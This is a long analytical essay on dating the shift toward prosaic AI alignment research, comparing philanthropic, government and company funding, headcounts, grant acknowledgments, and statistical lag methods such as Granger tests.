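Apart from the lower FTX figure and Open Philanthropy's start date, these numbers come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. LTFF accounts for very little of the money, but $1 million funds 40 LTFF grants of median size and only about four of Open Philanthropy's. For a study of individual researchers, the number of people funded may therefore be a better series than the amount.

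SFF's yearly totals rose from $5.5 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021, dipped to $18.1 million in 2022 and peaked at $42.3 million in 2023. They then fell to $24 million before rising to $34.9 million in 2025. These totals appear to cover all the causes SFF supports, since *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts only about $30 million for AI safety in 2023.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Recipients had to return many of the later payments. Named AI safety grants total $18.7 million in the 2026 history dataset, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates $32 million up to August. The dataset's comparison of its total with a launch pledge of about $160 million probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing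 pandemics.

Whether to include an unpaid FTX grant in the series depends on which explanation is being tested. A promise made in June 2022 could have persuaded someone to change topic even if the money never came, but it couldn't have paid for a research assistant.

Large sums from governments arrived in 2023. The dataset lists about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and related programmes, $74 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million from Canada, and smaller amounts from the US, Australia and the EU. The dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around then.

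That conclusion looks doubtful. Many of the government figures are announced multi-year budgets. Australia's covers four years and Canada's covers five, which makes Canada's about $7 million a year. The dataset also has no AI total for Open Philanthropy in 2025. A 2026 digest of funders counted about $400 million in public grants in 2025 from two of Open Philanthropy's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Even if a good part of that went to work outside AI, the rest would be far more than the $105 million that *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* projected for 2025 by extending its trend line. In any case, government funding came too late to start the turn to prosaic alignment, though it could have kept it going.

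### Four kinds of money in one dataset

The 2026 history dataset keeps four views of funding apart, because adding them together would count some money twice and mix things that aren't comparable:

- Itemised grants come to $763.6 million in 79 entries, some of which are a fund's total for a whole year or a government programme's budget.
- Donor totals give everything a funder spent on the subject in a year. For Open Philanthropy they add up to $304.5 million.
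- Equity comes to $268.5 million, which investors put into five safety and security companies in the hope of a return.
- Pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field overlap so much that the compiler never adds them up.

Open Philanthropy gave $176.8 million according to the list of single grants and $304.5 million according to the donor totals, presumably because the list is incomplete. LTFF's single grants add up to $6.4 million, which is more than its donor total of $3.6 million. A fund can't give away more in single grants than in total, so the two LTFF figures must cover different years or different grants.

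An analyst who used only one view could badly misjudge the funding for interpretability. The itemised view has just $1.04 million for it across all years, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million, made in November 2023, for interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Goodfire's $50 million is in the equity view, and none of the views includes the cost of Anthropic's interpretability team. An analyst relying on the itemised figure alone might conclude that researchers took up interpretability when almost nobody was paying for it, and wrongly count this as strong support for the evidence-driven explanation.

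The equity view also depends heavily on which companies it counts. It includes Goodfire but not Anthropic, which had raised more than $7 billion by the start of 2025. Anthropic's total would dwarf every other figure, and most of that money pays for building and selling models.

### How classification moves the peak

Analysts using Open Philanthropy's records also disagree about when its technical funding peaked. The dataset's donor totals put the peak in 2021, at $81.7 million, while *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* puts it in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, who was then running the funder's technical AI safety grants, gave much lower figures in an October 2023 post, *New roles on my team*.

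| Count | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History dataset, technical safety | $81.7 million | — | $24.6 million | About $28 million |
| *Brief analysis*, without evaluations | — | $62.1 million | $43.4 million | $10.8 million, projected |
| Cotra | Well below 2022 | About $25 million | About $25 million by October | — |

These counts can't all cover the same grants. Cotra wrote that giving in 2022 was considerably larger than in the several years before, so the 2021 total can't have been $81.7 million under her definition. The dataset's total probably includes policy or training grants that she would have left out. Her recollection is a little hard to reconcile with two awards from 2021: $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $9.4 million to Redwood Research. Counted by award date, they total about $20 million, but the Berkeley grant was for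 five years, and spreading it evenly over that period moves almost $9 million out of 2021.

Training programmes probably also explain much of the gap between Cotra and *Brief analysis*. *Brief analysis* divides grants into policy and non-policy, then counts all non-policy grants as technical, including those for field-building. A separate team at Open Philanthropy handled field-building. *Brief analysis* took a few hours to compile, classifies most grants by their names alone, and warns of errors.

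Its most striking result is that funding for technical work other than evaluations fell by 83% between 2022 and 2024. Some of that fall is real, since Cotra put most of her effort in 2024 into a call for benchmarks. But the 2024 figure is a projection from part of a year, and grants take months to appear in the database. According to the history dataset, Open Philanthropy put its 2024 spending at about $50 million, while the database showed $28 million. If the missing $22 million all went to technical work other than evaluations, that work received about $31 million, and its funding fell by about 50%.

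The funder's own labels are an unreliable substitute. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* covers 107 grants that the website labelled as AI work in 2022, but only three had that label in the downloadable version of the same database.

The analyst should decide beforehand what counts as technical, as with the definition of the turn. The analyst should also publish the label for every grant so that others can change the disputed labels and see whether the peak moves.

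### The people who make the grants

Funders can also want to give more money than their staff can handle. Cotra's *New roles on my team* shows how few people made Open Philanthropy's technical grants. Daniel Dewey led the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was running a team of Dewey, Olsson and, half-time, Asya Bergal. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, and Bergal the smaller ones, including a call for proposals that Beckstead had started. When Open Philanthropy made its awards for deep learning research in April 2022, nobody was in overall charge of the technical programme.

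Cotra started making grants in autumn 2022, as FTX was collapsing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she recalled that FTX's foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, and that she made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. FTX's bankruptcy determined the timing of those grants, so their dates don't show when Open Philanthropy came to favour the research. ChatGPT was released at around the same time, so anyone working from award dates could wrongly attribute the burst of funding to it.

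Cotra wrote in a 2023 comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy focused mainly on technical research grants. She had held off on open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. That October she thought that, with more staff, technical giving could "pretty readily double or more". For at least a year, then, grant totals understated how much Open Philanthropy wanted to spend. Her colleague Peter Favaloro later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, but added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

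The shortage of grant investigators continued into 2026, when one former grantmaker guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants. The grantmaker also recalled promising proposals that waited or failed because nobody had time to assess them.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 seemed to depend on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Open Philanthropy never had a detailed account of how each line of research would help. So a 2019 grant to an interpretability researcher may reflect confidence in the researcher and reveal very little about what Open Philanthropy believed about interpretability.

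This also weakens the incentive-driven explanation for those years, because researchers gain little by changing topic if the funder mainly judges the researchers rather than their topics. The 2021 call for work on deep learning is the obvious exception. Cotra's call for benchmarks, which opened in late 2023 and led to $25 million in grants, was even narrower. Applicants to these calls are the best place to look for any researchers who changed direction to suit Open Philanthropy.

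### Money inside AI companies

None of these series includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment staff and computing, and companies don't publish most of these figures. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates this spending by multiplying the approximate size of each company's safety team by typical pay, then roughly doubling the result to cover other costs. Its total for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

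The doubling is based on two nonprofits' tax returns. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood's were 3.3 times. Neither trains the largest models, so these ratios are a poor guide to computing costs at companies that do.

The estimate is even more sensitive to team size. It assumes 5 to 20 safety staff at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment. At $600,000 each, the figure the post uses for those two companies, they would cost over $300 million a year. The two estimates differ mainly in whether they count adjusting a commercial model to behave well as alignment research, and by the definition of prosaic alignment, much of that work probably counts.

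A data series that counts only philanthropic funding will also date the arrival of money too late, making belief look as if it came first. OpenAI had people working on alignment years before Open Philanthropy's deep learning awards, and Anthropic opened in 2021.

Several records could help estimate alignment spending where no figures are published. US nonprofits publish tax returns, which cover OpenAI's early years, and British companies such as DeepMind file annual accounts that include total staff costs. Both give only an upper limit on alignment spending, because they cover the whole organization. Job advertisements with salaries, combined with dated lists of team members, would give a closer estimate. Some papers also report how much computing their experiments used.

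Public promises are less useful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that computing for AI training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, 20% of its 2023 capacity would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 capacity.

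Dating a change doesn't require spending figures. A count of alignment staff at each company every six months would show when hiring sped up.

### Headcounts

One analyst estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance. In a 2025 update, the same analyst estimated about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Each organisation's figure is an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and research output.

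The totals for 2022 and 2025 are plausible, but the yearly series behind the update isn't suitable for dating when staffing grew, because it gives each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it opened. The series shows about 50 technical staff across the field in 2015. A commenter who was in the field then remembered at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high.

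This assumption creates an apparent hiring boom in the middle of the turn. The organisations in the 2025 table add up to 154 technical staff in 2020 and 264 in 2021. All 110 new staff come from nine entries with a founding date of 2021, and 40 of them are Anthropic's 2025 headcount. The 2022 version of the estimate assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line, so the same nine entries would add nine people in 2021. Neither rule is right, but an analyst using the newer series would see jobs jump before most papers on the new topics appeared, and might take this as evidence that researchers followed the jobs.

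The series also applies today's topics to earlier years. It counts all of OpenAI's safety staff as working on large language models from 2016, two years before the company released its first GPT model. It counts MIRI's staff as working on agent foundations throughout, including the years when MIRI's main project was something else.

The 2025 figures have gaps too. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 in the table, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The table also lists Apart Research twice. The same person suggested describing the total as the number of people at AI safety organisations, because many academics do this research without belonging to one.

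### Advertisements, staff pages and fellowships

Job advertisements have exact dates and describe the work an employer wants done. Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs on 29 September 2023 and added three more on Cotra's team within about two weeks. But according to *New roles on my team*, Cotra had already hired one person that year through a private round. Anyone relying on public advertisements would have missed this hire and dated her team's growth several months late. An advertisement can also lead to no hires, or to several.

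The number of vacancies doesn't show how hard the jobs were to get. In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a data scientist who had worked full-time on alignment for about 18 months described being rejected by many organisations in that time. The post also said that experienced engineers who understood alignment well weren't finding jobs in it. In a market like that, a few vacancies on a fashionable topic could influence hundreds of applicants, so the analyst should record the number of applicants for each job as well as the number of jobs.

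Archived staff pages help date individual arrivals. If a name is missing from a copy saved in March but appears in one saved in July, the person probably joined between those months. Because the pages give names, an analyst can also follow one person between employers and compare each move with what that person was writing at the time. This works well for nonprofits and university groups, but large companies seldom list their alignment staff, and any organisation can take months to update its page.

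Fellowship cohorts have the clearest dates. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received its first Open Philanthropy grant, $250,000, in 2019. At the time it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admitting 4% to 7% of applicants. It reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

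The size of a cohort depends on the programme's funding and number of mentors, and the mentors largely determine the topics. A rise in interpretability fellows might therefore just mean that more interpretability researchers offered to mentor. Applications are better evidence of what newcomers wanted. If MATS still has the forms on which applicants named their preferred mentors, the forms would show which agendas people preferred before anyone in the field had paid them.

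## Linking funders to papers through acknowledgments

Funding for prosaic alignment can double without any researcher changing topic, if the extra money goes to people already doing prosaic work. Yearly funding totals can't show whether this happened, but acknowledgments can help because authors use them to name their funders. Each acknowledgment links a funder to particular authors and a topic, so an analyst can compare what someone wrote before and after the first grant they credit.

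*Assessment of Sustainable Funding Impact by Exploiting Research Performance Indicators* (2022) reports that researchers performed better on average after a grant, but that funding had no significant overall effect on what they focused on. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for alignment research. It would need a control group, ideally applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected, because people without grants may also have changed topic between 2020 and 2023.

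### Extracting the funders

The first step is to find where the authors name their funders. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, did this by hand for 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011. Most authors named their funders in an acknowledgments or funding section near the references, but some used a footnote or the opening page. In one paper, the authors thanked a Japanese public funder in the acknowledgments but mentioned the research's company funding only in the conflict-of-interest statement.

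The next step is to separate funding from other kinds of help, because "support" can mean a grant, free software or encouragement. Grassano and colleagues counted an organisation as a funder only if they could be fairly confident that the support was financial. They excluded past fees for unrelated work, and did not assume that an author's employer had funded a paper unless the author said so. By these rules, an alignment researcher who thanks someone at Open Philanthropy for comments on a draft has not reported a grant. Listing Google DeepMind as an employer does not count as reporting funding either, and should be recorded in a separate column for employment.

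The analyst must then match different names for the same funder, such as the German Research Foundation and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft. Open Philanthropy needs at least three entries: Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. A search for "Coefficient Giving" alone would make the funder appear to have started work in late 2025. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) thank "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" for funding *Open Science, Closed Models*, and a program that doesn't match names could count that as two funders.

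Automatic matching of funders' names works worst for small funders. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) tried to match 7.4 million versions of funders' names to known organisations. They matched nearly all those that appeared at least 1,000 times, but only about a quarter of those that appeared fewer than ten times. In early trials, language models asked to check the matches tended to confuse organisations or be confidently wrong. Since alignment has few funders, an analyst would do better to compile a list of their names, abbreviations and programmes by hand.

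Even a perfect list of funders often doesn't show which authors each one paid. The cancer papers that credited any funder credited 3.3 on average. *Getting to the bottom of research funding* (Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues, 2021) uses acknowledgments to study how researchers combine funding sources, and argues that looking at one funder in isolation is too simple. Some authors give the initials of the person each grant supported. Where they don't, the analyst can look for the authors' names in the funder's database. If that doesn't identify who was funded, the analyst should leave the link to any one author blank.

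### What the databases miss

Several databases offer ready-made lists of funders. Web of Science, a large commercial index of research, began collecting them systematically in August 2008. In *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016) judged its data from before then unreliable.

Changes in how Web of Science collects funding data can also mislead. Liu, Tang and Hu (2020), in *Funding information in Web of Science*, found that the database had added funders from two other sources without adding the text of the acknowledgments. A search of that text alone would miss about 231,000 of the 9.7 million funded records from 2009 to 2018. The database also began systematic collection in 2009 for the sciences but in 2015 for the social sciences, so a chart of funded social science papers on AI governance could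 show a jump in 2015 caused by the start of collection.

Two teams have checked databases against the papers themselves:

| Database | Funded cancer papers with any funder recorded | Individual funders found, all subjects | Papers with every funder found, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 93% | 73% | 54% |
| PubMed (medical research) | 42% | — | — |
| OpenAlex (free, all subjects) | — | 64% | 42% |
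| Dimensions (commercial, all subjects) | — | 60% | 48% |

The first column comes from Grassano and colleagues, and the others from Dalsgaard and colleagues, who read 250 papers for Web of Science and 100 for each of the other two. The 93% is a lenient measure, because a database that finds one of a paper's five funders counts as successful. When Web of Science correctly recorded that a cancer paper was funded, it gave the wrong number of funders 32% of the time, more often too many than too few. One research team wrote that nobody had funded their study, then declared who had funded their institutions in the past. Web of Science listed all those organisations as funders of the study.

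When dating an author's first grant, missing a funder does more harm than including an extra one, because it makes the grant appear too late. If a database finds each acknowledgment with probability *r*, independently of the others, it will miss an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* funded papers before it finds one, which is 0.37 papers if *r* is 73% and 0.67 if *r* is 60%. For someone who publishes one funded paper a year, the first acknowledgment would appear four to eight months late on average. The error could be much larger for a small funder, since a database that doesn't recognise the funder's name may miss every paper it funded.

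These databases omit or poorly cover much alignment research. arXiv's records have no field for funders, and a forum post may mention a fellowship in its first line and a grant in a footnote, so the analyst has to extract funders from the full text. Trišović and Sivaloganathan did this for 104,226 papers that cite foundation models, the large AI models that people adapt to many uses. They used fixed rules to find the relevant passages and a language model to identify the funders. On 96 papers that they had labelled by hand, the language model scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

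They also found that 44% of the papers had no funding section or acknowledgment at all. In cancer research, a paper that names no funder usually had no outside grant. Grassano and colleagues emailed a sample of authors who had named no funder, and estimated that under 3% of all the papers had external funding but acknowledged none of it. Assuming the same of AI preprints would be risky, because their authors may not be required to disclose funding. Many machine-learning conferences also review papers anonymously, so authors leave out their acknowledgments until a paper is accepted. The analyst should take the date from a paper's earliest public version and the funders from its final one.

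### Who gets credit in AI research

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues (2025) looked for company funding in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took 78,333 funder names from Scopus, classified the common ones by hand, and then searched the rest for the companies they had identified. The share of papers crediting a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

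Company grants for AI research in general therefore grew fastest before most of the turn to prosaic alignment. This is weak evidence about alignment itself, because alignment makes up a tiny part of the sample. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Some of the longer rise, from 0.6% in 1998, may be due to better records, since Scopus began adding funding information only in 2013.

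Companies may have stayed interested despite the fall after 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that they were publishing more of their work outside conferences. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that the share of computer science papers with an industry author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. But the yearly number of papers in their whole collection almost tripled, so the number with industry authors probably rose.

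The best evidence for safety research comes from the conference tracker. Its makers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, LTFF in ten, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in eight.

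Open Philanthropy probably helped fund more than 120 papers, because it has also funded MATS and LTFF, and authors paid through either may thank only that organisation. MATS was the lead organisation on 48 papers, more than any other.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list, through either an affiliation or an acknowledgment. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, so about 85% of the growth came from papers with no such link. Nine papers is a small sample, but if the true share in 2019 had been the same as in 2026, the chance of five or more having a link would have been less than 1%. Missed links can't explain the fall in the linked share. About 380 more papers from 2026 would have needed a link to keep the share at its 2019 level, whereas the tracker's makers estimate that they missed only around 10% of affiliations.

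Alignment's specialist funders and employers thus seem not to have paid directly for most of the growth at conferences. This counts against the simplest incentive-driven explanation, that alignment grants paid for the new papers. The evidence tells us more about the boom that followed the turn than about the turn itself, since about 91% of the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later.

It also doesn't show that the other researchers were indifferent to money. Universities, governments and companies that aren't on the list presumably paid many of them. When Grassano and colleagues contacted researchers whose papers had no acknowledgments section, 61% of those who replied said their employer had contributed. Acknowledgments can also omit computing. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found only 940 papers whose authors credited free cloud computing or model access from companies, and warn that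 companies' internal budgets, computing and data don't appear in acknowledgments.

Acknowledgments also don't show whether the hope of a job influenced a researcher's choice of topic. A doctoral student might choose interpretability because Anthropic hires people who do it, yet thank only a university and a government research council. The analyst would count that student among the 85%.

### The delay from grant to paper

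An acknowledgment becomes public only when the paper does. If an analyst dates funding by the first paper that acknowledges it, the funding can never appear to come before the papers it paid for. A better method is to use the acknowledgment to identify the grant, then take the grant's dates from the funder.

Where the funder's dates are missing, the analyst needs an estimate of the delay between grant and paper. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides one for two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), using a database that links grants to papers through acknowledgments. The average number of papers per grant peaked about two to four years after the grant began. Among grants that began in 2011, whose papers could be counted over 14 years, about 35% of NSF grants and 25% of NIH grants produced at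 least half of their papers within the first year. Roughly half of the NSF grants and a third of the NIH grants did so within two years.

Alignment grants probably lead to papers sooner, because many are small and short and machine-learning researchers usually post preprints. When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, Qian and colleagues kept only the published one, which lengthens the measured delay. For alignment, six months to three years from the start of a grant to its main papers seems a sensible range to try. The analyst can then check whether the order of events is the same at both ends.

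The earliest papers that credit a grant can be misleading. A paper that comes out two months after a grant starts almost certainly reports older work. Paul-Hus and colleagues note that authors sometimes credit support they didn't receive, and a new grantee has an obvious reason to show quick results.

Suppose an invented researcher, Lena, studies adversarial robustness, which concerns how well models cope with inputs designed to fool them. She switches to interpretability to suit Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals:

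| Date | What happens | What her papers show |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Lena reads the call and drafts a proposal on interpretability | Nothing |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy awards the grant | Nothing |
| July 2022 | The grant starts | Nothing |
| October 2022 | She posts an old robustness project, finished on the new grant | First credit, old topic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Nothing |
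| November 2023 | She posts her first interpretability paper | Second credit, new topic |

Lena chose her new topic a year before ChatGPT was released, but an analyst who uses only the papers would date the change to November 2023 and the grant to October 2022. Her first paper to acknowledge the grant was on her old topic, so the grant would seem to have made no difference. ChatGPT came out between the two papers, so the analyst might well conclude that it had changed her mind.

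Allowing for the delay corrects part of the mistake. If the grant behind the interpretability paper started six months to three years before the paper, it started between November 2020 and May 2023. The grant is now a plausible cause, but so is ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's record of the grant could rule out ChatGPT. If the record describes the project as interpretability, Lena must have chosen the topic by the call's deadline of 10 January 2022, more than ten months before ChatGPT's release.

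The researcher's motive would still be uncertain. GPT-3 could have convinced her in 2020 that interpretability was promising, and she could have waited until someone would pay for the work. The papers, credits and grant dates would be the same as if the funding had changed her mind.

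## Estimating which series moved first

A paper usually takes longer to appear than a grant record, and that difference alone can reverse the apparent order of events. Let the true lag be the number of months by which a change in money follows a change in belief, with a negative number if the money came first. Then

observed lag = true lag + (recording delay for money − recording delay for belief)

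Suppose a group of researchers changes its mind about interpretability in month 0, and the change first shows in a paper in month 14. A funder commits money in month 6, and its database lists the grant in month 9. Funding changed 6 months after belief, but the grant was recorded 3 months late and the change in belief 14 months late. The observed lag is therefore 6 + 3 − 14 = −5 months, which makes funding appear to have changed first.

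Equal delays in the two series cancel, however long they are, so the analyst mainly needs to know how much the delays differ. Dating funding by the acknowledgments in papers would add the delay from grant to paper that Qian and colleagues measured, which could reverse the direction of the error.

In brain imaging, measurement delays can reverse the apparent order of events. Functional MRI records changes in blood that follow the activity of neurons by several seconds, and the delay differs between regions. *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* warns that a region that becomes active second can therefore show up first. For *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) scanned six rats with a form of epilepsy. A Granger test on the raw scans identified the striatum, deep in the brain, as the source of the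 seizures. When they estimated each region's blood response and removed it, the same test identified part of the cortex instead. Electrode recordings confirmed the second result, with the electrical spike appearing in the cortex an average of 10 milliseconds before it reached the striatum. The raw scans had been misleading because the cortex had by far the slowest blood response. Alignment research has no equally direct measurement, and the nearest equivalent is probably a dated project document.

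In ice cores, trapped air is younger than the ice around it, so whether temperature or carbon dioxide appears to have changed first depends on how researchers estimate the age difference. *Asynchrony between Antarctic temperature and CO2 associated with obliquity* cites two estimates for the end of the last ice age in East Antarctica, one in which warming and the rise in carbon dioxide began together and another in which warming began 800 years before the rise, give or take 600. *Extracting causation from millennial-scale climate fluctuations in the last 800 kyr* compares several more estimates and concludes that they all need a well-calibrated time scale for both series.

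A poor rule for dating grants can add years to a funder's apparent lead. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, compared eight funders' grants with a program that detects emerging topics in biomedicine. Where NIH had funded a topic before the program flagged it, the median lead was 87.6 months. But Gracia had dated each project by its first year while reading the text of its later renewals, so a project that began in 2010 could count as 2010 funding for a topic that first appeared in its 2020 abstract. Dating each year's record separately cut the median lead to 57.6 months. Both medians leave out topics that NIH funded after the program flagged them, so neither could have been negative.

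### Why growing series correlate

Correct dates don't help much if both series simply grow. From 2019 to 2025, the conference tracker's count of safety papers has a correlation of 0.83 with a person's age, because both go up every year. A similar correlation between papers and alignment funding would be no more informative.

Two unrelated series can correlate even if neither is growing. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) shows that the ordinary correlation between two unrelated walks does not settle near zero as the walks get longer. Its standard deviation stays at about 0.49, so correlations of 0.5 in either direction are common. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, do a little better, with standard deviations of 0.47 for Spearman's rho and 0.33 for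 Kendall's tau.

Longer series make the usual significance tests less reliable. With 2,000 observations, Spearman's test treats any correlation beyond ±0.044 as significant at the 5% level. Xie and Zhu proved that the chance of a false positive between two unrelated random walks approaches 100% as the walks get longer, because the threshold shrinks without a matching fall in the correlations.

One remedy is to compare yearly changes. A person's age changes by one every year, so it can't explain why the number of papers rose by 5 in one year and 374 in another. Taking changes also turns a random walk back into its independent steps. But it magnifies measurement error. If each year's count has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 papers, the error in the change between two years has a standard deviation of about 7.

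Using each agenda's share of papers and grants removes field-wide growth. But shares can have trends too, as safety's share of conference papers does, so an analyst may also need to use yearly changes in shares.

Another common approach is to keep the original values and add a straight-line trend to the regression. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) cites work showing that the regression can still show false relationships if the trend changes partway through. Alignment has this problem, since the tracker's count grew by at most 17 papers a year up to 2022, then by 53, 269 and 374 in the next three years.

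### Correlation at different lags

The simplest way to estimate a lag is to slide one series along the other and see where they match best:

*r*(*k*) = correlation between *B*(*t*) and *M*(*t* + *k*)

The analyst calculates the correlation between belief, or a proxy for it, at time *t* and funding at time *t* + *k* for a range of lags *k*, then picks the lag with the highest correlation. A positive lag means belief moved first. The method assumes that the lag stayed the same throughout and that the two series don't share a trend.

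Longer lags leave fewer pairs of observations. With ten annual points, a lag of three years leaves seven pairs and a lag of six leaves four. Correlations from fewer pairs vary more by chance, so the highest correlation is quite likely to occur at a long lag even if the series are unrelated.

Medeiros, Quigley and Revie (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora*, used this method on economics. From 17,877 journal articles published between 1970 and 2018, they estimated how much of the literature belonged to topics associated with Nobel prizewinners. They then compared each topic's share with citations to the prizewinners' work at every whole-year lag from −10 to +10 years. In five of the nine comparisons, the best lag was within a year of zero. The best lag was ten years for Claudia Goldin's work on women in the labour market and nine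 years for work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on political institutions. Medeiros and colleagues took both to mean that the topic grew before the citations did.

Those two leads are hard to trust. The best lag, ten years, was also the longest tested, so the correlation might have kept rising beyond it. The study also correlated the original values rather than yearly changes, even though it had shown that all the topics trended upwards. In Goldin's case, the correlation was only slightly higher at ten years (0.67) than at zero (0.59).

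Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues used far more topics but shorter series in *The Influence of Biomedical Research on Future Business Funding* (2024). They compared 10.9 million biomedical papers with 63,488 US government grants to small businesses, across 10,873 topics, yearly from 2010 to 2021. For each topic, they added up the match between the two series at every lag where papers came first, then divided it by the same sum for lags where grants came first. If the ratio was above 1, they counted papers as leading. Papers led in 85–88% of topics when they used the number of papers and grants, and in 74–76% when they used citations and dollars.

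Each series had only 12 points, and the lags ran to 11 years. At the longest lag, only one year of papers is compared with one year of grants. The ratio can also mislead if, as the formula suggests, it was calculated without subtracting each series' average. Suppose the number of papers on a topic fluctuates around a constant level while grants rise steadily. Most of the grants come late in the period, so more papers precede them than follow them. The ratio then comes out above 1, and papers seem to lead even though their number shows no trend.

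### Change-point detection

An analyst who wants to date one turn can look for a break in each series and compare the two dates. In the simplest version, the analyst splits the series at every possible date *c* and chooses the one that minimises

(sum of squared distances from the average before *c*) + (sum of squared distances from the average from *c* onwards)

This method assumes that the series was level, changed abruptly once, and was level again, so it gives poor results with growing series. If a count doubles every year for ten years, from 10 to 5,120, the method finds a break at the start of the ninth year, even though the growth rate never changes. If the data stop two years earlier, the break also moves two years earlier. An analyst who had papers up to 2025 and grants only up to 2023 could easily conclude that money moved first just because the grant data end earlier.

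Taking logarithms turns steady doubling into a straight line, so the analyst can look for a break as a change in slope. The method returns a date whether or not there was a break, so the analyst has to compare the result with a model that has no break, using a threshold that accounts for having searched every date. If researchers moved gradually, or their papers took varying times to appear, the estimated break will fall somewhere in the middle of the rise. If the estimated dates for the two series each have a standard error of one year and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.4 years, so a one-year gap is very weak evidence of which series moved first.

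### Granger tests

A Granger test asks whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. The analyst fits two equations, shown here with two lags:

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*Y*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*Y*(*t* − 2) + error

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*Y*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*Y*(*t* − 2) + *c*₁*X*(*t* − 1) + *c*₂*X*(*t* − 2) + error

If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums of squared errors of the shorter and longer equations, and *n* is the number of usable observations, the test statistic is

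*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / 2] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − 5)]

A large *F* means *X* helps predict *Y*, though it doesn't show that *X* causes *Y*. The analyst then swaps *X* and *Y* and repeats the test. If funding predicts later beliefs but beliefs don't predict later funding, funding changed first. If each predicts the other, the result is consistent with feedback between them.

The test requires both series to be stationary, meaning that their average and variability don't drift over time, or to keep a stable relationship with each other as they drift. Alignment papers and grants have both grown too fast to be stationary, so an analyst would normally test their yearly changes instead.

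There are far too few annual data points for this test. Ten years of data with two lags leave eight observations, because the first two years lack the two earlier values the equation needs. The equation with both series has five parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom, so *F* must exceed about 9.55 to be significant at the 5% level. Adding the second series must therefore remove 86% of the error left by the first series' own past. Using yearly changes instead of levels loses another observation and raises that requirement to 95%.

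| Data | Observations | Parameters | Degrees of freedom | Critical *F* | Share of remaining error the other series must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, two lags | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9.55 | 86% |
| The same in yearly changes | 7 | 5 | 2 | 19.0 | 95% |
| 120 months, 12 lags | 108 | 25 | 83 | 1.87 | 21% |
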